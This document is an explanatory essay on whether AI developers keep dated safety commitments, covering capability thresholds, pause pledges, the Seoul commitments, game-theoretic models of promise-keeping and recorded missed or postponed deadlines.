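# Whether AI Developers' Dated Safety Commitments Hold: Capability Thresholds, Pause Pledges and Postponed Deadlines

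## What a scheduled safety commitment is

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about any it finds. These risks include help with making biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond what people can oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

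METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The other nine are Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Most such risk management remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover Californian and European legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice (OpenAI, 2026).

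Much of a framework consists of promises about what the developer will do later. A scheduled commitment is a promise that falls due at a point the developer fixes in advance, by a date, an interval, an order of steps or an event. Other promises are open-ended, such as a promise to keep investing in safety research.

### How the parts of a framework connect

A scheduled safety commitment has four main parts. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability. Required safeguards are the security and deployment measures the developer attaches to that level. The consequence is what the developer must do, or stop doing, while those measures are missing.

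The cybersecurity rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contain all four. OpenAI evaluates its models during development and before release, and compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools and without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. At High, OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before release. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

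That halt ends when OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which can come well before it has built them. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. OpenAI makes all of these determinations itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes a recommendation, management approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but in late October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still listed the April 2025 text as current.

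Other frameworks can be less complete. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. In seven, the developer stated that it intended to draw out a model's full ability during tests. Without this, a developer can set a strict threshold but test too weakly to detect that a model has reached it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, complained in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

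### What the Seoul signatories promised

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

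AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In the second, each signatory commits to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". Each signatory also commits to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds. The third paragraph covers the mitigations meant to keep risk within them.

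The fourth paragraph contains the pause commitment. Signatories commit to having processes under which they further develop and deploy a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. The other paragraphs cover risk assessment across a model's life, continued investment, internal roles and resources, public transparency (with an exception for sensitive commercial information), and the role of outsiders in checking adherence.

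Signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework showing how they had done this, and some missed the deadline.

The promise not to develop a model at all depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself and on the company's own assessment of whether a model exceeds them. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they tell the public and give reasons. Raising a threshold therefore breaches the letter of the Seoul text only if the company fails to disclose or explain the change.

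### Four kinds of schedule

The Seoul deadline is an example of a calendar date, although strictly the signatories named an event and left the day open. A later summit would have given them more time. Once the French hosts settled on February 2025, anyone could check which companies had published by then.

A scheduled safety commitment can recur at a stated interval. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, its public assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months.

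A commitment to an order of steps requires the developer to do one thing before another. Magic, a developer of coding models, promised to build detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models. Such a promise has no date, and it never falls due if the developer never takes the later step. It still has some force, because the developer usually wants to take that step. OpenAI now has a similar rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and from there to outside customers.

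A commitment with a capability trigger falls due when a model reaches a stated level of ability, as in OpenAI's rule on Critical cyber models. Researchers often call these "if-then commitments". Developers also combine different kinds of trigger. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of improvements following initial training.

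A trigger sets a due date that nobody knows in advance. If *c(t)* is the dangerous capability of a developer's best model at time *t*, and *θ* is the threshold, the commitment falls due at the first moment when *c(t)* ≥ *θ*. That date depends on how fast the models improve.

The developer does not observe *c(t)* directly. It learns of the crossing only when an evaluation detects it, and infrequent or weak tests delay detection. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A developer can also postpone the date without mentioning it, by raising *θ*.

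OpenAI's Critical rule had been in the April 2025 framework for almost sixteen months when it began to take effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold. An outsider could date the trigger to either finding, and the two were announced almost four weeks apart.

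### Goals, forecasts and recommendations

Frameworks also contain statements that resemble commitments but don't bind anyone. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". It counts present-tense descriptions of practice at full strength, on the grounds that a company that writes "we test every model" in a policy document intends to keep doing so. Even this broad definition excludes much of what frameworks say.

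Anthropic's current policy distinguishes its goals from its commitments. Since February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment, Anthropic has separated its plans as a company from its recommendations to the industry, and has put many of its plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the items in the Roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also highlights this line, and adds that in Anthropic's view a failure to reach the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic does commit to reporting whether it reached them, so it can miss a goal without breaking a commitment if it reports the shortfall.

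A forecast describes what a developer expects to happen, and a developer whose forecast proves wrong has not broken a promise. Anthropic, for example, writes that it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard against the misuse of its models for known biological and chemical weapons, but that it cannot guarantee this against attackers who adapt.

A recommendation describes what developers in general should do. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that late in 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This proposal sets out an order of steps. It would become a commitment if a named company promised to follow it regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now declines to make that promise about its own recommendations.

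### Six outcomes, and how to tell them apart

A scheduled commitment can end in six ways. The developer can keep it or miss it. It can postpone the commitment by moving the due date without changing the content, or redefine it by changing the wording so that it falls due later or requires less. It can also remove the commitment, or rely on an escape clause, a provision written in advance that allows a departure under stated conditions. A commitment has lapsed if it ends without being performed, whether through a miss, a removal or silence.

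Suppose that an invented developer, Larkfield, publishes this promise: "By 30 June 2027 an outside security firm will try to steal the weights of our most capable model, and we will publish its findings, unless our board states publicly that they would help attackers." (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

| Outcome | What Larkfield does | What an outsider must see |
|---|---|---|
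| Kept | Publishes the firm's findings on 24 June | The findings, their date, and enough about Larkfield's unreleased models to know that the firm attacked the most capable one |
| Missed | Lets 30 June pass with no findings, no board statement and no change to the text | The text in force on 30 June, and the absence of anything published under it |
| Postponed | In May, changes the date to 31 December | Both versions, and the day on which the new one took effect |
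| Redefined | In May, changes "most capable model" to "most capable released model", then publishes on time | Both versions, compared word by word |
| Removed | In May, issues a new version without the promise | Both versions, and any companion document to which the promise could have moved |
| Excused by an escape clause | Publishes no findings; the board states in June that they would help attackers | The clause in a version older than the dispute, the board's statement, and some evidence that the statement is true |

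Whether a developer has missed a commitment or only postponed it depends on whether it changed the date before the deadline passed. If Larkfield changes the date in July, it has missed the commitment first and postponed it afterwards. Anthropic's update log (Anthropic, 2026) contains a small case of this. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month interval ran out, and its new policy lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay did little harm, but outsiders know about it because Anthropic chose to report it.

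Redefinition is harder to catch because Larkfield publishes something on the promised day and appears to have kept its word. Zhu's test helps by treating an edit as material if it changes the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence. The added word "released" narrows the scope and may exclude the model that thieves would most want. A reader needs the old text to apply the test, but Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label.

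When a developer removes a commitment, readers can at least see that it is missing. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise about the order of steps, which was to define the evaluations for its next AI Safety Level (its name for a tier of safeguards) by the time it developed models at the current level. It recorded the decision in its changelog and gave a reason, so readers can easily classify the outcome.

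Escape clauses vary in how much an outsider can check. Larkfield's board must at least make a public statement. Anthropic now promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. This promise applies only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. An outsider would need Anthropic's evidence about its rivals to judge whether the company had properly relied on that condition.

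All of this assumes a promise as definite as Larkfield's. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the developer had kept them.

A trigger makes a commitment harder for outsiders to check. Suppose Larkfield promises to run the same test within sixty days of finding that one of its models can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and a year passes without Larkfield reporting such a finding. It may have had no model that reached that level, it may have had one and not tested it, or it may have tested the model and kept the result private. To know which happened, an outsider needs the evaluation results and the dates on which Larkfield obtained them.

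## Why a sincere promise can fail when it falls due

With better information, outsiders could tell whether a developer had kept its word, but that would not by itself give the developer a reason to keep it. A company can promise in good faith to pause, know exactly when the promise falls due, and still prefer to carry on when that day comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best for the company when it made the promise is no longer best when the time comes to act.

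### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they don't believe it when it announces that it will refuse to pay. They build, and the government pays for the levees.

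The general version has two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, *π*₁ and *π*₂, and people make decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Society's welfare *S* depends on all four. People choose *x*₁ partly according to the policy they expect later, so *x*₁ = *X*₁(*π*₁, *π*₂), and their later decision is *x*₂ = *X*₂(*x*₁, *π*₁, *π*₂). A government that waits until the second period and then picks the best available policy satisfies this condition:

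∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*π*₂ + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0

A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would satisfy a longer one:

∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*π*₂ + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ + ∂*X*₁/∂*π*₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁) = 0

The extra term measures how people's expectations of second-period policy affect what they do in the first period. By the second period *x*₁ has already happened, so a government that reconsiders has no reason to count that term. The conditions coincide only if expectations have no effect on early decisions, or if those decisions make no difference to welfare. Otherwise the government does worse by choosing well at each moment than by following a rule it could not reopen. In the paper's main application, a government that chooses monetary policy afresh in each period ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

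The argument assumes a government that knows what its actions will do and wants the best for everyone. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should not have discretion, but the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even when all households are identical and nobody's interests conflict.

A pause promise has the same structure. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises to stop training if its models reach a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready. In response, legislators may put off a law, and cautious researchers may take jobs at the company. Larkfield already has these benefits by the time the promise falls due, and pausing will not earn them again. Meanwhile, customers who expect Larkfield to keep training anyway will build their products around its next model,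 and investors who expect the same will pay for the data centres to run it. Like the houses on the flood plain, these products and data centres make it more expensive for Larkfield to pause.

### How a promiser binds itself

Two decades earlier, Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had argued that people can make a statement about their own future conduct believable by changing their incentives so that the statement becomes true. He imagines a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he will pay no more achieves little, since the seller knows that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that he will refuse.

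A weakness of the bet is that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Whether a commitment holds therefore depends on who can cancel it and whether that person can be persuaded.

Schelling points out that a corporation's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to rely on its promises. Where no court will enforce a promise, the promiser can stake its reputation instead, but this works only if people know what it promised and can see what it then did. A developer that trains its models in private can easily publish a promise to pause, but outsiders may have no way to see whether it paused.

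### The keep-or-break calculation

A small model puts these pieces together. Let *C* be what a pause would cost the developer when the promise falls due. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders detect a breach, *F* the penalty if they do, and *L* the loss of credibility that the developer expects from breaking its word. If the developer looks only at its own interest, it keeps the promise when

*C* ≤ *pF* + *L*

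Here are invented figures for Larkfield, in millions of dollars, for a pause of three months.

| | At signing | Two years later, when the promise falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the pause | 40 | 400 |
| Value of ground lost to rivals | 20 | 200 |
| **Cost of pausing (*C*)** | **60** | **600** |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty (*F*) | 60 | 60 |
| Expected loss of credibility (*L*) | 50 | 150 |
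| **Loss from breaking (*pF* + *L*)** | **80** | **180** |
| Better choice for Larkfield | Keep | Break |

At signing, Larkfield's managers could do this calculation and honestly conclude that they would pause. Two years later, their business is ten times larger and rivals are close behind, but the penalty hasn't changed. Larkfield's credibility has tripled in value, which isn't nearly enough to make pausing worthwhile. For that, the penalty would have to rise from $60 million to $900 million, or to $450 million if detection were certain.

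The promise would fail even if everyone had foreseen the growth. Suppose that Larkfield and everyone else can predict the figures in the right-hand column, and agree that the promise has a one-in-four chance of ever falling due. If people believed the promise, their goodwill would be worth $200 million to Larkfield. Keeping the promise would cost $600 million if it fell due, or $150 million on average, leaving an average gain of $50 million. But legislators and recruits can see that Larkfield would do better to break its word when the promise fell due, so they give it nothing for the promise. Larkfield would be $50 million better off on average if it could make itself unable to break the promise.

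### Adding a second firm

Larkfield's rivals face the same choice, and what Larkfield should do may depend on what they do. The table below adds a second invented developer, Ostrey. The first number in each cell is Larkfield's payoff and the second is Ostrey's, in arbitrary units.

| | Ostrey pauses | Ostrey proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Larkfield proceeds** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

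Each firm does better by pausing if the other pauses (10 rather than 7) and by proceeding if the other proceeds (4 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If Larkfield puts the chance that Ostrey will pause at *r*, it expects 10*r* from pausing and 7*r* + 4(1 − *r*) from proceeding, so it pauses only if *r* is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Two firms that both prefer a joint pause can therefore fail to get one because each moderately doubts that the other will pause.

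In a variant of this example, the only change is that a firm proceeding alone earns 14 instead of 7, perhaps because it would capture most of the market while its rival paused.

| | Ostrey pauses | Ostrey proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Larkfield proceeds** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Larkfield and Ostrey each do better by 4 if they proceed, whatever the other does. Both therefore proceed and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would get by pausing together. Greater confidence in the other firm does not help, because a firm that is sure its rival will pause can get 14 by proceeding instead of 10 by pausing.

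In the assurance game, a conditional promise ("we will pause if you do") is enough if each firm can see whether the other has paused. Neither firm needs a penalty to keep the promise, because each wants to pause once it knows that the other will. Even an unconditional promise can work if the other firm believes it. If Ostrey is certain that Larkfield will pause, Ostrey's best reply is to pause too.

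In the prisoner's dilemma, Larkfield gets nothing from an unconditional promise to pause, because Ostrey proceeds and gets 14. A conditional promise can do better, but only if something enforces it. If Ostrey pauses first, Larkfield gains 4 by breaking its word, so the penalty for doing so must be more than 4. With that penalty, Ostrey can expect 10 from pausing and 4 from proceeding, so it will pause. Schelling analysed a game with this structure and reached the same conclusion. One enforceable promise is enough if the other party moves first, but if both must move at once, both must be able to make one.

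He also suggested a way to manage with less enforcement. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they divide the money into many small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. Larkfield and Ostrey could also divide a ten-week pause. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma spread evenly over the weeks, a firm that cheats in the third week gains 0.4 once. If the other firm then stops pausing, the firm that cheated loses 0.6 in each of the seven remaining weeks, or 4.2 in total. The arrangement is weakest at the end, because a firm that cheats in the last week loses nothing afterwards unless the two expect to deal with each other again.

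The table that fits real developers depends on what a firm would gain by proceeding alone. A company might put that gain below 10 if it fears an accident with its own model or a public reaction that would damage the whole industry. A company that expects a lead of a few months to decide the market would put it higher. Two firms may also value it differently, in which case one faces an assurance game and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

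### An escape clause with a price

All this is a reason for binding a promiser as firmly as possible, but nobody can foresee everything. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) noted that central banks can write rules for events that recur but not for wars, market panics or "horizon-expanding inventions". They proposed that a central bank should follow a simple rule and incur a fixed penalty whenever it departed from it. If the penalty is large enough but not too large, the bank keeps to the rule through small shocks and overrides it only in large ones.

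The stronger the bank's constant temptation to create a little inflation to raise output, relative to the shocks it faces, the more often it should follow the rule. In the paper's worked example, *k* measures that temptation, and shocks are equally likely to take any size between −*U* and *U*. If society cares equally about output and stable prices, the best share of the time to follow the rule, *q*, satisfies *q*² + *q* = 2*k*/*U*. When *k* is 37.5 per cent of *U*, the bank should follow the rule half the time. At 72 per cent, it should do so four-fifths of the time, and once *k* is as large as *U*, it should always follow the rule.

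In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the option of dismissing the banker, though doing so would hurt the government. After a small shock, dismissal would do the government more harm than good, so the banker can hold inflation down. After an extreme shock, the government would gain from dismissing the banker, who gives way to avoid it. The government gets most of the credibility of a strict rule and some flexibility when it needs it most, but the banker responds to ordinary shocks less than the government would like.

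Larkfield could adopt a similar clause. Suppose it may set aside its pause promise by paying $300 million into a fund it doesn't control, and breaking the promise without paying would cost it more. It would then pause if pausing cost $60 million or $250 million, and pay if pausing cost $600 million. If the price were $50 million, it would pay instead of pausing even in ordinary conditions. At $5 billion, it would have to pause even if, say, hospitals urgently needed a repair that only the new model could make.

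Flood and Isard want central bankers whose preferences are close to society's, so that a large shock to the bank is also a large shock to the public. The analogy with central banks fails on this point, since a developer's cost of pausing can reach $600 million simply because its sales have grown. A fixed price would release Larkfield from its promise in a good year for business, even though nothing had happened that the public would regard as an emergency.

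Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studies governments that fix their exchange rate but may change it in a crisis, and finds two further difficulties. First, the penalty for using the escape clause must fall on the policymaker personally, for instance as a salary cut, because a penalty spread over society does not bring the policymaker's choice into line with the best rule. Second, even the right penalty can fail. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raise unemployment and make devaluation more attractive. The result can be much worse than if the government could never change the rate. For Larkfield, the danger is that rivals who expect it to use its clause will press ahead, making a pause more damaging to Larkfield than the penalty for escaping it.

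Few real escape clauses let a party leave a commitment by accepting a penalty. Anthropic's promise to delay development, for instance, instead applies only while the company has a significant lead.

### If amending the text costs nothing

A developer has another way out. It can change the promise before it falls due. Let *A* be the cost of amending the text. The developer now compares three costs and picks the lowest, so it keeps the original promise only if

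*C* ≤ min(*pF* + *L*, *A*)

If *A* is zero, the developer pauses only when *C* ≤ 0, meaning that pausing costs it nothing or benefits it. It would pause in those cases without any promise, so the commitment doesn't constrain it. A heavier penalty for breach makes no difference, and Larkfield could face a billion-dollar fine without ever paying it. A low *A* has almost the same effect. If an amendment brings Larkfield a week of criticism that costs it $20 million, its promise fails even if a pause costs only $60 million, the figure at signing.

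Obstfeld argues that central bank policymakers will always "exercise full discretion" without some mechanism to commit them. In Schelling's terms, a developer that can rewrite its own framework is both the buyer who made the bet and the third party who can release him from it. The people the promise protects have no part in the negotiation.

In practice, developers lose something by amending a commitment. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to explain changes publicly, so their *A* is the trust they lose by explaining, which may be very little if few people compare the old text with the new. Kydland and Prescott suggested slowing changes down instead, by having Congress legislate rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years, except in emergencies.

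### Telling learning from opportunism

The case for easy amendment is serious. A developer that wrote a threshold in 2023 was guessing about models that did not yet exist. It may have chosen a test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, or required a safeguard that engineers later found useless. Holding the developer to the old text would then waste effort and could leave people less safe. The formula from Flood and Isard supports easy amendment up to a point, because the larger the possible surprises, the smaller the share of the time a fixed rule is best. A company that expected to be held to every early guess might also promise very little.

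But ignorance can equally be a reason for a fixed rule. Kydland and Prescott argued that until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle, governments should avoid active intervention and rely on simple policies such as constant tax rates. Someone who doesn't understand a system may do more harm by adjusting the rule than by leaving it alone. Ignorance is also as good a reason to tighten a promise as to loosen it.

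Knowing that a developer changed its promise tells us little about why. A better test is whether the developer would have made the same change, on the same evidence, if pausing had cost it nothing. If so, it learned something about the danger or the safeguards. If the change makes sense only because pausing had become expensive, it was opportunism in the economic sense, even if the managers sincerely believed their reasons.

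Suppose Larkfield raises its threshold for biological weapons after outside scientists show that its test mostly rewarded answers found in any textbook. Larkfield would have made this change even if it had nothing to lose from a pause. Now suppose it raises the threshold because a competitor has released a stronger model. The release affects how much Larkfield would lose by pausing, but it is not evidence about whether Larkfield's own model is dangerous. It could still be a good reason to proceed, as the assurance game shows, but then Larkfield should have made its promise conditional on what competitors did.

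Real cases can be harder to classify. Anthropic, for example, switched from evaluating every three months to every six to avoid rushed testing. Rushed tests may well miss things, but a developer with unlimited time and money might have hired more testers and kept the shorter interval. To settle the question, an outsider would want evidence that the quarterly tests had been worse.

A developer's stated reason for not keeping a promise is, by itself, weak evidence of its actual reason. Schelling observed that someone who backs out of a commitment needs an "excuse", preferably a reinterpretation of the commitment that the other side will find persuasive. An opportunistic developer will therefore offer the same kind of reason as one that has learned something. Evidence that an independent expert can check is harder to fake, particularly if it dates from before the promise became hard to keep.

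The direction of a developer's changes over several years also helps show whether it is responding to evidence. A developer that revises only in response to evidence should sometimes tighten its promises and sometimes loosen them, because if it expected to loosen a threshold later, it would already have reason to loosen it now. If each direction were equally likely and the changes were independent, the chance of eight loosenings in a row would be 1 in 256. Real revisions are rarely independent, since one discovery can lead to several changes. A developer may also have set strict initial thresholds as a margin for error and expected to relax them as it learned more. It can guard against suspicion by stating that intention in the first version, along with the findings that would justify a change.

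## Calendar deadlines that AI developers set themselves

Calendar deadlines are the easiest scheduled commitments to plan for and to judge, yet some of the clearest recorded misses involve deadlines that only required developers to publish a document.

### Frameworks due by the Paris summit

The deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted fell on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced its grades for the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

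METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the first weeks after the summit, covers all twenty signatories, including the four that joined late. Eleven had published a framework, though xAI's was a draft. Seven had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put IBM and Samsung in a separate group. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework that addressed severe risks, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

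METR recorded whether a company had a framework, while The Midas Project checked whether the framework contained what the company had promised. Meta had published a framework, but it fell short on The Midas Project's test. Meta promised some security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The pause commitment in the Seoul text has no exception for cost or rivals' behaviour, so a company could meet the deadline with a framework that promised less than the company had agreed to.

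The date had some effect. Meta released its framework, and Google a revised one, in the week before the summit, and that timing is hard to explain otherwise. But the effect faded quickly. By December 2025 METR's count had risen only from eleven to twelve, with the addition of NVIDIA. In the keep-or-break calculation, detection was certain but the penalty *F* was zero, so the only deterrent was the loss of credibility *L*, which eight signatories evidently found bearable.

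xAI gave itself a second deadline. Its draft of 10 February 2025 promised a revised version within three months, which made 10 May the due date. TechCrunch reported at the time that xAI let the day pass without acknowledging it. The final framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late.

### Three days late, then an interval twice as long

Anthropic's three-day overrun in 2024 was far shorter, but it led to a larger change in the promise. Anthropic said that its teams used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, that this made the evaluations more informative, and that the old definition of the interval was ambiguous. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that frequent testing had held back more comprehensive tests and better methods.

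Anthropic reported other shortfalls in the same self-review. It had replaced some tasks in its test of autonomous abilities, although one reading of the policy required amending it first. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer mentioned in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had posed at most minimal risk to safety. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

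One objection is that the remedy was out of proportion to the delay. The evaluations overran the three-month interval by about 3 per cent, and Anthropic doubled it to six months. A grace period of two weeks would have covered the delay. Doubling the interval also doubles the longest time a dangerous ability can go unnoticed, from three months to six. If such an ability is equally likely to emerge at any time between two rounds of tests, the average time rises from six weeks to three months.

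Anthropic kept its separate rule requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a large new training run could trigger tests before the interval ended. This makes a longer interval safer, but it doesn't show that doubling the interval was necessary.

### Two promises with loose terms

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework and said it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. When it released the revised version in February 2025, it said it had built the framework into its process for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. By its own account, then, it met the date. But the date was a target, which is weaker than a promise, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the framework was fully implemented without a list of the steps involved.

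In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged to the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, but did not say how much the team would get each year. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

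The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still spend the promised amount on similar work. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, because OpenAI has not published the necessary accounts. Unlike in the invented Larkfield case, OpenAI promised a fixed quantity, a share of the computing power it had in 2023. That quantity became a smaller part of its resources as it bought more chips, so the promise should have become easier to keep. If Fortune's sources were right, the promise failed in the first year, when the 2023 chips were still a large part of what the company owned.

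### The White House commitments of 2023

Other early promises had no due date. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments covered matters such as external testing, protecting model weights and public reporting, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulation dealt with the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against evidence it had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

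OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3, and the average was about 53. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 for the eight that signed in September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because no company scored above 66.7 per cent, and even if the other five had all scored that, the average would be 20.8 per cent.

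These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Some high scores are also generous, because companies that make no audio or image models got credit for labelling such content. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know.

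The researchers recommend that future signatories say what they have done about each commitment, for instance in a report six months after signing. Anthropic (2026) now has a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, which it updated in July 2026, although the company writes this account itself.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) hopes the public dates will act as a "forcing function" that helps people in different departments agree on priorities. All full-time staff can read the unredacted version.

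In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic calls these dated items public goals rather than commitments, and that even its commitments hardly deserve the name. Non-binding goals can still reveal something about a developer's habits, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps each goal's old wording and target date. Anthropic had closed seven goals by late November 2026.

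Anthropic clearly met three of its deadlines. On 29 March, three days early, it finished an internal report on how long to keep customers' data. It had also promised to follow the report with either a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none. In May it announced that there would be none, saying that internal processes would create enough pressure to act. By 30 September it had a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights. On 6 October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic judged this success itself, but it used a test it had published in February.

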